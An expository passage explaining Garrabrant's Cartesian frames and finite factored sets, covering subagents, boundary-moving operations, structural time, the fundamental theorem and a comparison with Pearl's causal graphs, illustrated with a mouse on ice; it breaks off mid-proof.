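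*Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, the ninth post in Garrabrant's series, describes an additive subagent as having fewer options and a multiplicative one as having less refined options. A mouse that promises to go right has given up going left. If the mouse is instead paired with the ice, it can still go either way, but choosing right only narrows the pair's four options to two, and the ice determines which of them happens. The post calls the part missing from an additive subagent its "brother" and the part missing from a multiplicative one its "sister". The brother of a person who has promised to carry an umbrella is the version of herself who promised not to, while a football player's sister is the rest of the team, and the mouse's is the ice.

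The same difference appears in the inner game M. For an additive subagent, M has only one column, because the subagent alone determines what the larger agent does. For a multiplicative subagent, M may have many columns, but every option of the larger agent must appear somewhere in it.

The decomposition theorem states that these two kinds are enough. C is a subagent of D if and only if there is a frame K such that C is a multiplicative subagent of K and K is an additive subagent of D. The proof takes only a few steps:

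1. Suppose C is a subagent of D. By the currying definition, there is a game M, with options of D in its cells, that produces C.
2. Some options of D may never appear in M. Delete their rows from D and call the result K. Since K is D with fewer rows, it is an additive subagent of D.
3. The remaining rows are unchanged, so looking up the cells of M in K gives the same worlds as looking them up in D. M therefore produces C from K as well.
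4. Every option of K appears in M, so C is a multiplicative subagent of K.

In the other direction, additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent.

The theorem applies, for example, to the original mouse and a stronger mouse that can smell and never slips. The stronger mouse can end up always on the right, always on the left, always at the cheese or always away from it. The original mouse is a subagent of it, but the game M for this pair contains only "always right" and "always left". Deleting the stronger mouse's other two rows leaves K, a mouse that never slips and cannot smell. The original mouse and the ice are then the two members of K. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* has a more natural example, in which a group of children commits to playing football instead of baseball, and Alice then becomes one player in the football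 team. According to the post, other cases may split less naturally. The mouse is one of these, since it is odd to describe the weaker mouse as having committed to ignoring the smell and then formed a team with the ice.

A second theorem in the same post shows that more options and a less varied environment are the only things that can make one agent at least as strong as another. A morphism from C to D exists exactly when deleting columns and then adding rows can turn C into D, up to equivalence.

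### Four operations on a table

Garrabrant and colleagues also give four operations for building these related frames:

- Committing keeps a chosen set of the agent's options and deletes the other rows.
- Assuming does the same to the environment's columns, as in the earlier case of a mouse that never slips.
- Externalizing moves part of the agent's choice into the environment.
- Internalizing moves part of what the environment settles into the agent.

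Committing and assuming discard possibilities. If the mouse commits to going right, for example, only one row is left. Externalizing and internalizing keep every possible world but change what the agent settles and what the environment settles, so they are the operations that move the boundary. They have the opposite effect on the environment, so when the slip joins the mouse, the environment shrinks from the ice and cheese together to the cheese alone. In the transposed table, the cheese is a multiplicative subagent of the ice and cheese together.

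Internalizing is less simple than the table at the start of this section suggests. The operation starts from a partition of the environment's states. To internalize the slip, put the mouse's four original columns into two parts, "grips" and "slips". The agent now picks one of these parts as well as a direction, which gives it four options. The environment must then supply one state from whichever part the agent picks. Its new states are therefore rules that name one state for each part, and there are four such rules:

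| | Cheese right either way | Cheese left either way | Right if grips, left if slips | Left if grips, right if slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses right, grips | RR | RL | RR | RL |
| Chooses right, slips | LR | LL | LL | LR |
| Chooses left, grips | LR | LL | LR | LL |
| Chooses left, slips | RR | RL | RL | RR |

In the last two columns, which are new, the side of the cheese depends on whether the mouse slips. No two rows match any longer, so the four options do not collapse to two. The agent still controls the mouse's position, since the mouse stays on the same side across each row.

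A variant of the operation reverses the dependence by partitioning the columns by the side of the cheese. The environment still picks the side, and the agent chooses a rule that determines, for each side, whether the mouse grips or slips. Combining the four possible rules with the two directions gives eight options, which collapse to four. Under one of these the mouse always reaches the cheese, and under another it always misses. This agent controls whether the mouse eats, as well as where it ends up.

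The original mouse is a multiplicative subagent of all three larger agents. Putting the ice inside the agent can produce any of the three, because a partition into "grips" and "slips" doesn't determine whether the cheese stays put when the slip changes. To get the simple table with two columns, the modeller has to specify that the slip and the side of the cheese are separate components that can vary independently.

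Externalizing works the same way in the opposite direction. It starts from a partition of the agent's options, lets the environment pick the part, and leaves the agent a rule that names one option for each part. For example, one can internalize the side the cheese is on and then externalize it again. After the first step, the mouse picks both the cheese's side and its own direction. After the second, the environment picks the side again, but the mouse keeps a rule that gives a direction for each side. The possible rules are always right, always left, towards the cheese and away from it, so the mouse can now respond to where the cheese is, which it couldn't do at the start.

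Moving the fact into the agent and out again does not change a mouse that could already smell. Garrabrant shows that, for any agent with at least one option, a fact is observable exactly when these two moves give an equivalent frame. So one can define observation by moving the boundary, without mentioning conditional policies.

### Coarser and finer worlds

The modeller also decides how detailed the worlds are. Suppose W is a detailed set of worlds, V is a less detailed one, and a function p sends each world in W to the world in V that contains it. Coarsening a frame over W means replacing every entry w in its table with p(w).

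Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with an agent who may ask for chocolate. Depending on the environment, there is only an orange, only an apple, an orange and chocolate, or an apple and chocolate. The worlds record which snack the agent gets:

| | Orange | Apple | Orange and chocolate | Apple and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
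| Does not ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

The agent enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3. If the worlds record only these levels, the first two columns become identical, and so do the last two. The collapsed table is:

| | Only fruit | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| Does not ask | 2 | 2 |

The entries no longer show the kind of fruit, but the agent still has two options. If it liked all three snacks equally, every entry would be the same and the agent would have only one option. Coarsening can merge an agent's options, but it cannot create new ones.

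It also preserves the agent's control over any event that we can still describe. In the detailed table, the agent can prevent getting chocolate by not asking, but cannot ensure getting it. In the coarse table, the agent can likewise prevent level 3 but cannot ensure it.

Observation is different, because an agent can gain it when we describe the worlds in less detail. The original mouse, for example, cannot smell. Suppose we stop recording its position whenever the cheese is on the left. Both directions then lead to the same world if the cheese is on the left, so the policy "go right if the cheese is on the right, otherwise go left" has the same results as always going right. Every other conditional policy also matches one of the mouse's two options, so by definition the mouse observes which side the cheese is on, even though it has learned nothing.

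Going from coarse worlds back to fine ones takes extra information, since level 2 could mean an apple or an orange. Garrabrant and colleagues get this information from another frame, whose options are the coarse worlds and whose environment determines the remaining details. The currying definition of a subagent uses the same construction. For a player, the coarse world is what the team does, and the team's environment determines the rest.

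They hope these tools will help with what Savage called the problem of small worlds, the problem of determining when the best act in a simplified table is also best in a more detailed one. In the snack example, the best act stays the same because the coarse worlds keep exactly what the agent cares about. In general, the framework can express the step from one table to the other, but without probabilities it cannot show that the same act stays best.

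### An attempt at time

So far, an option has been a single choice, even if it is a plan that takes years to carry out. Garrabrant ended his series by trying to represent an agent that persists through time. If worlds are complete histories, each moment gives a partition that groups together the histories that agree up to that moment. Later moments give finer partitions. Externalizing everything the agent has already settled by a certain moment gives the agent as it is at that moment.

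In his example, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe sees it and picks the second, and Yosef sees that and picks the third. Yosef has eight options, because he can combine either first digit with any of four rules for picking the third digit based on Zoe's. Although he sees the second digit before he picks the third, he does not observe it in this frame. To observe it, he would have to be able to condition his whole choice on it, including the first digit, which Zoe may be copying.

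Externalizing the first digit gives the later Yosef. He has sixteen options, one for each way of making the third digit depend on the first two, and the environment has four states, one for each pair of earlier digits. He observes the second digit and no longer controls the first.

Garrabrant proves that this trade holds in general. As the partitions get finer, the set of events the agent controls can only shrink, and the set it observes can only grow. Likewise, people learn more and have less left to decide as time passes.

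However, the theorem holds for any sequence of ever finer partitions, including one that treats Yosef's third digit as the earliest. The modeller supplies the order, and the theory describes what happens to the agent along it. Garrabrant also sketched a way to derive an order from the frame itself. One would list the pairs of partitions for which some subagent could choose one while observing the other, and see how fine each can be given the other. He did not develop the idea, and wrote that he had much more to say about time.

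In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), Scott Garrabrant describes much of his research over the previous few years as an effort to save the concept of time from the causal loops that arise in decision problems. For example, a chess player's move depends on the reply she expects, and that reply depends on her move.

He told Filan that he had wanted frames to derive time from something more basic, and that he was unsatisfied when he finished them. He objected that the theory takes as given the outcome function, which maps an option and a state to a world. He had come to think that this function should be derived too. The theory also assumes that the pairs of options and states form a product, so that one can change the agent's part without changing the environment's.

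The three versions of the mouse with the ice inside it support this complaint, since they differ only in which things can vary independently of each other. Garrabrant's next framework starts from independent variation. According to the talk transcript *Finite Factored Sets*, the set to factor corresponds to a frame's option-state pairs, not its worlds.

### No preferred boundary

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant says one of his aims is to make notions such as input, output and time less dependent on exactly where one draws the boundary. In the mouse example, control still depends heavily on the boundary, but the relation between the frames does not. Given the function from direction, slip and cheese to worlds, the mouse is a multiplicative subagent of the mouse and ice.

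This is useful when several descriptions apply at once, as with a corporation and its departments. Garrabrant and colleagues want to use it to study whether rational individuals can form an irrational group. Social choice theory usually does this by combining the members' preferences over a fixed list of alternatives. A frame for the group gives it options of its own, which may differ from those of any member. Once frames include probabilities and utilities, one could therefore judge the group and its members by the same standard, such as maximising expected utility.

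Nothing in the calculus makes one boundary better than another. One can keep internalizing until the environment has a single state and the agent picks the world, and every frame over those worlds is a subagent of that final frame. No theorem determines where to stop. When Filan asked whether some restriction in the later framework could separate agents from everything else, Garrabrant answered that he saw no good reason to want one there, because he was trying to avoid having to decide what counts as an agent. A biologist who counts the mouse's slips as part of the mouse and a modeller who leaves the ice outside can therefore state exactly how their tables are related, but this gives neither of them a reason to adopt the other's table.

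## Finite factored sets: variables, histories and time

A Cartesian frame has two components that vary independently, the agent's options and the environment's states. A finite factored set can have any number of such components, called factors, and none is labelled "agent" or "environment". Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, defines when two variables are unrelated and when one comes before another. The modeller has to supply the order in time for a Cartesian frame, but in a finite factored set it follows from how the set of worlds splits into factors.

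### Writing a set as a product

A factorization of a set is a collection of its partitions, called factors, such that each factor has at least two parts and, for any choice of one part from each factor, exactly one element lies in all the chosen parts. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

Garrabrant presents factorizations as the dual of partitions, which split a set into non-empty subsets. The definition of a factorization is that of a partition with subsets replaced by partitions, "non-empty" by "having more than one part", and disjoint union by Cartesian product. The sizes of the parts in a partition add up to the size of the set, while the numbers of parts in the factors of a factorization multiply to give that size.

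The four worlds RR, RL, LR and LL, which record the side the mouse ends up on and then the side of the cheese, make a good first example. They split into two pairs in three ways. Position separates RR and RL from LR and LL, the side of the cheese separates RR and LR from RL and LL, and success (whether the mouse eats) separates RR and LL from RL and LR. The set has four factorizations:

- a single factor with four parts, one for each world;
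- position and cheese;
- position and success;
- cheese and success.

Any two of the three pairings together identify the world. If the mouse is on the left and eats, for example, the world is LL. All three together are not a factorization, because no world has the mouse on the right, the cheese on the right and a hungry mouse. One pairing alone is not a factorization either, since "the mouse is on the right" leaves two possible worlds.

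A set with a prime number of elements has only the trivial factorization, which has a single factor. For other sizes, the number of factorizations grows quickly. A set of 6 elements has 61, a set of 12 has 13,638,241, and a set of 24 has about 4.5 × 10²¹. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a standard reference for such counts, did not list this sequence, and he added it in April 2021.

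### What a variable depends on

Each of the eight worlds in the first example is a combination of the mouse's choice, the slip and the side of the cheese. These three partitions form a factorization because each of the eight combinations corresponds to exactly one world, so every other variable is a function of the three.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. The mouse's choice and the slip together determine its position, and neither does so alone, so the history of its position consists of those two factors. The history of whether the mouse succeeds also includes which side the cheese is on.

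| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Choice | choice |
| Slip | slip |
| Side of the cheese | cheese |
| Position | choice, slip |
| Success | choice, slip, cheese |

A constant has an empty history, and the history of two variables taken together is the union of their histories.

Every variable has a smallest set of factors that determines it, contained in every other set that does. Suppose J and K are sets of factors that each determine a variable X. Given two worlds that agree on every factor J and K share, we can build a hybrid world that has the first world's values for the factors in J and the second world's values for all the others. The hybrid agrees with the first world on J, so it has the same value of X. It also agrees with the second world on K, because the two original worlds agree on the factors K shares with J. It therefore has the second world's value of X too. This means the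 two original worlds have the same value of X, so the factors J and K share are enough to determine it.

Garrabrant calls the function that builds these hybrids a chimera function. The argument works only if every hybrid exists, which a factorization guarantees. It would fail if we treated position, cheese and success as three factors of the four worlds. The set containing only position would determine position, and so would the set containing cheese and success, but the two sets share no elements.

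Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. The mouse's position is orthogonal to the side of the cheese, and its choice is orthogonal to the slip. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restates the theory in terms of random variables and calls this relation structural independence.

### Time without a clock

In the ordering called structural time, a variable X comes before a variable Y if Y's history contains all of X's history, and strictly before if Y's history also contains something more. The mouse's choice comes strictly before its position, and its position comes strictly before its success.

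In *Factored Space Models*, factors are sources of randomness. If someone reveals the factors one by one, in any order, the revealed factors always fix the mouse's choice either before they fix its position or at the same time.

Structural time can differ from the order of events in the story. The cheese is on the ice before the mouse moves, but the side of the cheese and the mouse's position have no order in structural time, because neither history contains the other. Someone could just as well put the cheese down after the mouse has stopped. Two different variables can also have the same history. For example, the mouse's position and the more detailed variable that records both position and choice each depend on choice and slip. Each variable then comes before the other, so "before" has to include "at the same time".

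One can also define the order using only orthogonality. X comes before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. If Y's history contains X's, then a variable whose history shares no factor with Y's also shares none with X's. Conversely, if X's history contains a factor that Y's lacks, that factor is a variable orthogonal to Y but not to X. In the mouse example, the side of the cheese is orthogonal to position but not to success, so success does not come before position. Garrabrant holds that this is a natural way to understand time even outside his framework.

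### Other factorizations of the same worlds

The order of the mouse's choice, position and success depends on the factorization. The eight worlds have others, and two of them give quite different results:

| Factors | History of choice | History of position | History of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| choice, slip, cheese | choice | choice, slip | choice, slip, cheese |
| position, slip, cheese | position, slip | position | position, cheese |
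| success, slip, cheese | success, slip, cheese | success, cheese | success |

With success, slip and cheese as factors, the order is reversed. Success (whether the mouse ate) and the cheese's location together determine the mouse's position, and those two factors plus the slip determine its choice. So success comes first, then position, then choice.

There are 1,681 factorizations in all. Eight is 8, 2 × 4 or 2 × 2 × 2, so three types are possible:

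- There is one trivial factorization, with a single factor of eight parts.
- There are 840 with three two-part factors. One can label the eight worlds with the eight triples of 0s and 1s in 8! = 40,320 ways. Swapping 0 and 1 in any of the three places, or reordering the places, leaves the partitions the same, so each factorization appears 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 48 times among these labellings.
- There are 840 with a two-part and a four-part factor. Here one can rename the two parts in 2 ways and the four parts in 24, so each factorization again appears 48 times among the 40,320 labellings.

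In the trivial factorization, all variables that are not constant have the same history, so none of them are orthogonal to each other and they all happen at the same time. If the two factors are the side of the cheese and a four-part factor that combines choice and slip, the choice, the slip and the position all happen at the same time, but the side of the cheese is still orthogonal to them.

The definition does not favor factorizations in which the mouse's choice is a factor. Eight worlds can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and by symmetry each split is a factor in 96 factorizations. The mouse's choice, position and success are three of these splits, and many of the others have no everyday name. Naming choice, slip and cheese as the factors is therefore a substantial assumption about what varies independently of what. It is a smaller assumption than a Cartesian frame requires,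 because it does not specify which factor is the agent.

Probabilities can narrow down the possible factorizations. If the mouse chooses each side half the time, the factors in all three rows of the table are independent, whatever the odds of slipping and of finding cheese on the right. If it chooses right with probability 0.6 and the other odds stay the same, only the factors in the first row are independent. Garrabrant mainly aims to infer an order in time from statistical facts like these.

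An observer may also not see every factor. A factored space model consists of a product of hidden factors and a function from that product to what an observer sees. For instance, if the hidden factors are choice, slip and cheese, the function can map each combination to the resulting position and the side the cheese is on, so that eight hidden worlds produce four observed ones. Garrabrant and colleagues note that every probability distribution over observations has a trivial model with one factor and may have many other models.

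### When conditioning joins histories

Learning a fact can make independent variables dependent. In an example from *Factored Space Models*, someone tosses two coins independently, and each coin is a factor. The history of the first coin's result contains only that coin. If an observer learns that the coins match, only the outcomes 00 and 11 remain. Each result then determines the other, so a sensible definition of history should include both coins in the history of the first result.

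The conditional history of a variable X, given an event E, is the smallest set J of factors that meets two conditions:

- within E, the factors in J determine X;
- E is itself a product of a condition on J and a condition on the other factors.

The second condition means that if we take two worlds in E and combine the first world's values for the factors in J with the second world's values for the rest, the resulting world is also in E. For the matching coins, the set containing only the first coin fails this condition, because combining the first coin of 00 with the second coin of 11 gives 01, which is not in E. The set containing both coins passes, because the resulting world is then the same as the first world. So the first coin's history contains both coins, and by the same argument, so does the second coin's.

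Without the second condition, a smallest set would not always exist. Among the worlds 00 and 11, either coin alone determines the first coin's result, but the set containing only the first coin and the set containing only the second have no member in common.

Two variables X and Y are orthogonal given an event if their conditional histories share no factor. They are orthogonal given a variable Z if they are orthogonal given each value of Z.

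For the mouse, let Z be the position, and suppose the mouse is on the right. Either it chose right and gripped, or it chose left and slipped. Combining the choice from one case with the slip outcome from the other would not put the mouse on the right, so the condition constrains choice and slip jointly. Choice and slip were orthogonal before the observer learned the position, but given the position, both have the history {choice, slip}, so they are no longer orthogonal.

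Given that the mouse is on the right, the history of success, by contrast, shrinks from all three factors to the cheese alone. Only the side of the cheese now determines whether the mouse eats, and the event "the mouse is on the right" places no restriction on the cheese, so the second condition holds for the set {cheese}. The history of success now shares no factor with the history of the choice, and the same is true if the mouse is on the left. Choice and success are therefore orthogonal given position, although their histories share a factor when position is not given. This agrees with the conditional independence found in the first section.

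### The fundamental theorem

The definitions so far involve no probabilities. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects them with statistics. It states that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are conditionally independent given Z in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. For the mouse, three numbers fix such a distribution: the probabilities that it chooses right, that it slips and that the cheese is on the right.

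A single distribution is not enough, because independence can be a coincidence. Let d be the probability that the mouse chooses right and s the probability that it slips. The probability that it slips and ends up on the right is s(1 − d). If slip and position were independent, this would equal the probability of slipping times the probability of ending up on the right. The difference between the two is

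s(1 − s)(1 − 2d).

This is zero if d is one half, which is why slip and position were independent for a mouse with no preference between the sides. It is also zero if the mouse always slips or never does. For all other values, slip and position are dependent, as the theorem requires, because both their histories include the slip.

To show that orthogonality implies independence, fix a value of Z and let E be the event that Z has this value. Let x be an event about X and y an event about Y. Let J be the history of X given E. The history of Y given E lies entirely outside J, and E is the product of a condition on J and a condition on the remaining factors. Let a be the probability of the condition on J, and b the probability of the condition on the rest. Requiring x as well only tightens the condition on J, which lowers a to some a′. Requiring y only tightens the condition on the rest, which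 lowers b to some b′. (Either probability may also stay the same.) Since the factors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

- E has probability ab;
- x and E together have probability a′b;
- y and E together have probability ab′;
- x, y and E together have probability a′b′.

Independence given E means P(x, E) · P(y, E) = P(x, y, E) · P(E). Both sides equal aa′bb′, so the equation holds. This form also covers the case where E has probability zero.

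The opposite direction is harder to prove. Garrabrant first proved it by assigning a polynomial to each event and studying how the polynomials factor. *Factored Space Models* gives a proof by co-author Matthias Mayer that works more directly with the effect of changing one factor's probabilities. Here, a factor is *relevant* to an event A, given E, if changing that factor's probabilities alone can change the probability of A given E. Mayer's proof has three steps.

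1. Suppose A and B are independent given E in every distribution that makes the factors independent. Let P and Q be two such distributions that differ only in one factor, and suppose both give E a positive probability. Their average also makes the factors independent, since only one factor differs. Writing out the independence of A and B under P, Q and the average, and cancelling terms, gives (P(A|E) − Q(A|E)) · (Q(B|E) − P(B|E)) = 0. So the change from P to Q leaves the probability of A or that of B where it was.

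2. The same factor might still affect A when P changes to Q and affect B for some other pair of distributions. But if it affects A for one pair, it also affects A for every pair close enough to that one, since probabilities vary continuously. By step 1, it affects B for none of these nearby pairs. The change in B's probability, once one clears the denominators, is a polynomial along any path that mixes one pair gradually into another. A polynomial in one variable that is zero at infinitely many points is zero everywhere, so the factor never affects B. No factor is therefore relevant to both A and B.

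3. The history of A given E consists of exactly the relevant factors. It is easy to see that a factor outside the history is irrelevant, because its probabilities cancel out of P(A|E). Most of the work in the proof goes into the converse. Mayer shows that, given E, the irrelevant factors are jointly independent of the relevant ones. Applied to a distribution that gives every world a positive probability, this means that E is a product of a condition on the relevant factors and a condition on the rest, as the definition of history requires. The relevant factors also determine A within E. Otherwise one could change only irrelevant factors and move from a world in A to a world outside it, which would change the probability of A from one to zero.

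By steps 2 and 3, the histories of A and B given E share no factor. A variable's history is the union of the histories of the events in which it takes each of its values, so the result also holds for variables.

Slip and position illustrate the first step. Suppose the mouse chooses right with probability 0.6. Raising the probability that it slips from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the probability that it ends up on the right from 0.55 to 0.5. Both probabilities change, so both brackets in the equation are nonzero, and slip and position cannot be independent in all three distributions.

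### Coincidences and open sets

Garrabrant and colleagues strengthen the theorem by requiring independence only in some non-empty open set of the distributions that make the factors independent, rather than in all of them. For example, the set could contain all such distributions within a small distance of a given one. This is enough, again because the condition for independence is a polynomial equation. If the equation holds throughout a small region, it holds along part of every path from that region to another distribution, and therefore along the whole path.

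The formula shows that slip and position are independent in infinitely many distributions, since s can take any value as long as d is one half. But these distributions form a thin slice rather than an open set, and the slightest preference for one side makes the two variables dependent, unless the mouse always slips or never does. If two variables stay independent under every small change in the probabilities, their histories must be disjoint.

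Even with the stronger theorem, one cannot infer orthogonality from a single set of frequencies, however accurate, because the frequencies come from one distribution and the theorem is about a region around it. To infer that two variables are orthogonal from their independence in the data, one has to assume that the probabilities are not balanced in some special way.

Some balanced distributions do not fit the theory well. Suppose the mouse and the cheese are each equally likely to be on either side, and the four worlds RR, RL, LR and LL each have a probability of one quarter. Position, cheese and success are then independent in pairs, although any two of them determine the third. But they cannot all be orthogonal in pairs. If position shared no factor with cheese and none with success, it would share none with the two together. Since the two together determine position, its history would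 have to be empty and position would be a constant, which it is not.

According to Garrabrant and colleagues, independence is about whether one variable carries information about another, while structural independence is about whether the same source of randomness influences both. The difference is a practical problem for Garrabrant, who wants to infer an order among mathematical statements from the probabilities a reasoner gives them. He expects the uniform distribution on four possibilities to come up often in this work, at least approximately, and does not know how the inference should treat it.

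### Infinitely many factors

The theory assumes finite sets, but many physical variables have infinitely many possible values. A mouse on a real floor can stop at any point, not only in one of three squares. Garrabrant wants an infinite version partly because it might describe continuous time. Structural time relates any two variables directly and does not require each step to have a next one, so one can keep refining the description of a process.

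The fundamental theorem does not hold in general for infinite sets. Garrabrant's counterexample uses the set of all subsets of the natural numbers. One can picture each subset as an infinite row of coins, where coin n shows heads if n is in the subset. Each coin is a factor. The variable X records whether all the coins show tails, and Y records whether they all show heads. Both depend on every coin, so they should not be orthogonal.

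But suppose the coins are independent and coin n shows heads with probability pₙ. The probability that all the coins show tails is positive only if pₙ approaches 0 as n grows, and the probability that they all show heads is positive only if pₙ approaches 1. So at least one of the two events has probability zero, which makes it independent of every event. X and Y are therefore independent in every distribution that makes the coins independent, even though they share all their factors.

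Even the definition of history causes problems when there are infinitely many coins. Let Z record whether the number of heads is finite. Changing one coin never affects Z, so the other coins are always enough to determine it. No coin is therefore in every set that determines Z, and if we define the history as the intersection of those sets, it is empty. Z is then orthogonal to itself, although it has two possible values. Garrabrant suspects this may be an advantage. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, an event that no finite number of independent coins can affect has probability zero or one, and is therefore independent of itself.

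He considers three ways to extend the definitions. First, one could keep the intersection and accept such cases. Second, one could call two variables orthogonal if one set of factors determines the first variable and another set, with no factors in common, determines the second, and then derive time from orthogonality. Third, one could call two variables orthogonal if they are orthogonal under some merging of the factors into finitely many groups. In 2021 he preferred the third option, because he conjectured that only it keeps all the rules that orthogonality obeys in the finite case. If there are finitely many factors but some have infinitely many parts, histories exist as before. He conjectured that the fundamental theorem also holds in that case, though his proof for the finite case does not carry over directly.

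"Countably Factored Spaces" was published in 2021 under the name Diffractor, and is in the Alignment Forum's collection *Finite Factored Sets*. It extends the theory to compact metric spaces, which include closed and bounded regions of ordinary space, and allows a countably infinite number of factors. Its approach is closest to defining history as an intersection, and Diffractor claims that history, orthogonality and time remain well defined.

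In more general spaces, the intersection may not determine X when we condition on a continuous variable. Suppose we condition on the exact temperature of the ice, and each single temperature has probability zero. We need a rule that assigns to each temperature a set of factors sufficient to determine X. If we remove some factors from the rule at only one temperature, it remains sufficient with probability one. But we can do this at any temperature, so the intersection of all the altered rules lacks those factors at every temperature.

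*A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) therefore defines the history as a minimal rule of this kind, unique except on an event of probability zero. To prove that a minimal rule exists, it shows that the intersection of two sufficient rules is sufficient, as is the limit of a chain of ever smaller ones. It then applies Zorn's lemma, a standard tool for finding minimal elements in infinite collections. It also proves that structural independence implies independence, and for the converse it again uses factors that carry no information about an event.

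Disregarding events of probability zero also changes the two coin examples. If the probability that all the coins show heads is zero, then the variable that records whether they do is constant with probability one, so its history needs no factors. The same is true of the variable that records whether the number of heads is finite, because by the zero–one law it is also constant with probability one.

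## Factored sets against causal graphs: which variables, in what order?

Pearl's theory of causal inference often makes it possible to infer the order of cause and effect from statistics, without experiments. It requires a list of variables and the joint probabilities of their values. Garrabrant calls the theory a deep advance but objects that its conclusions depend heavily on the list, which the theory provides no way to infer from data. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may base all later reasoning on the wrong variables.

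One could drop the list, start with a set of worlds and a probability for each, and treat every partition of the set as a variable. A set of four worlds has 15 partitions, and a set of eight has 4,140. But many of these variables are functions of one another. For example, the mouse's choice and whether it slipped together determine its position. According to Garrabrant, the standard version of Pearl's method has no tools for inferring an order among variables related in this way without data from interventions.

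His alternative keeps all the partitions and replaces the graph. In the slides for a talk on the framework, Garrabrant pairs the main notions of the two theories:

| Causal graphs | Factored sets |
|---|---|
| A given list of variables | All partitions of a given set |
| Causal graph | Finite factored set |
| A path of arrows from X to Y | X comes before Y in structural time |
| X and Y have no common ancestor | X and Y are orthogonal |
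| d-separation | Conditional orthogonality |

### Particles and their mean

A causal graph is a perfect map of a probability distribution if its d-separations match the independences in the distribution exactly. This requires both the Markov condition, that d-separated variables are independent, and faithfulness, that independent variables are d-separated. Garrabrant and colleagues show that there is generally no perfect map when some variables are functions of others.

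Their example has a list of quantities, the mean of the list, and an effect of the mean. We can think of the energies of the particles in a gas, their average, and a thermometer reading equal to the average plus some independent noise. Three facts hold:

- Given the mean, the particles are independent of the reading, because they affect the reading only through the mean.
- Given the particles, the mean is independent of the reading, because the particles already fix the mean and the reading cannot add anything.
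- The reading is not independent of the particles and the mean taken together.

No graph matches all three facts. If one did, the third fact would require a path from the reading to the particles or the mean that is unblocked when nothing is observed, and which therefore contains no collider. Suppose this path reaches the mean before any of the particles. The stretch up to the mean has no collider and does not pass through the particles, so observing the particles does not block it. The mean and the reading are then not d-separated given the particles, which contradicts the second fact. If the path reaches a particle first, the same reasoning contradicts the first fact.

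The natural graph is particles → mean → reading. It fails on the second fact, because observing the particles cannot block the direct arrow from the mean to the reading. Garrabrant and colleagues report that an extension of d-separation for nodes that are functions of their parents does not cover this case either.

The mouse's world has the same structure. The pair of choice and slip is the detailed description, the position is the coarse one, and eating is the effect. The pair determines the position and affects eating only through it.

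A factored space can represent the gas, at least if the energies and the noise take finitely many values. Its factors are the particles and the noise. Given the particles, the mean is constant, so its history is empty and it is orthogonal to the reading. Given the mean, the particles' history contains only particles and the reading's history contains only the noise, so the particles and the reading are orthogonal. When nothing is given, the reading's history includes the particles, so the reading is not orthogonal to the particles or the mean.

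Researchers who work with graphs can also handle several levels of description through causal abstraction, which gives each level its own causal model and relates the models by a transformation. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that one reason for using separate models is that the fine and coarse variables do not fit into a single graph. Other proposals add constraints to a causal model, but they keep a fixed list of variables and lack a rule like d-separation for reading off independences.

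### Intersection and composition

The argument about the gas uses a rule called intersection, which holds for d-separation. If X is independent of Y given Z, and of Z given Y, then X is independent of Y and Z together. The rule also holds for statistical independence when every combination of values has a positive probability. But if one variable is a function of another, some combinations have probability zero, and the rule can fail, as it does for the gas.

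A second rule, composition, has no conditions on the evidence. If X is independent of Y and X is independent of Z, then X is independent of Y and Z together. Garrabrant and colleagues compare how three relations behave under these rules and under four more basic ones, the semigraphoid axioms, which include symmetry:

| Rule | Statistical independence | d-separation | Structural independence |
|---|---|---|---|
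| Semigraphoid axioms | always holds | always holds | always holds |
| Intersection | can fail | always holds | can fail |
| Composition | can fail | always holds | always holds |

Encryption shows how composition can fail for statistical independence. A key of fair random bits can encrypt a message by flipping each message bit wherever the key has a 1. The key alone carries no information about the message, and neither does the encrypted text, but together they reveal it completely. In a factored space with the message and the key as factors, the encrypted text has both in its history, so it is not orthogonal to the message. The encrypted text and the message are statistically independent only because the key's bits are exactly fair.

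Under structural independence, this independence therefore counts as a coincidence of the probabilities. But exact balance is not always an accident, since a cryptographer makes the key fair on purpose. This matters when inferring an order from data.

### Inferring that the choice comes first

Suppose the mouse chooses right with probability 0.6 and slips with probability 0.25, and an observer records only its choice and its position:

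| | Ends up right | Ends up left |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses right | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Chooses left | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Choice and position are dependent, so a causal graph must connect them. An arrow from choice to position fits the data, and so does an arrow from position to choice. In the second case, the mouse is on the right with probability 0.55, and the probability that it "chose" right is 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82 if it is on the right and 0.15/0.45 ≈ 0.33 if it is on the left. These numbers reproduce the whole table. A common cause of both variables would fit too. Testing whether the two variables are independent can't distinguish these graphs, because all of them allow the variables to be dependent.

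Garrabrant resolves a two-bit example of the same form by considering a third partition of the four worlds, which records whether the bits are equal. For the mouse, choice and position are equal if it grips and unequal if it slips. Choice and slip are independent, since the probability of a slip is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25 if the mouse chose right and 0.10/0.4 = 0.25 if it chose left. Position and slip are dependent, since the probability of a slip is 0.10/0.55 ≈ 0.18 if the mouse is on the right and 0.15/0.45 ≈ 0.33 if it is on the left.

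Garrabrant infers an order from these facts by considering every factored space model of the observed worlds, including models with hidden detail, so he does not have to assume that the four observed worlds are themselves a product. An orthogonality database lists some triples of variables X, Y and Z for which X and Y are orthogonal given Z, and others for which they are not. The database implies that one variable comes before another if it does so in every model that agrees with all the entries.

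Two entries are enough for the mouse. Choice is orthogonal to slip, and slip is not orthogonal to itself, which means that it is not constant. The proof has four steps:

1. Position and slip together determine the choice, so every factor in the history of choice is in the history of position or of slip.
2. Choice shares no factor with slip, so the whole history of choice lies inside the history of position.
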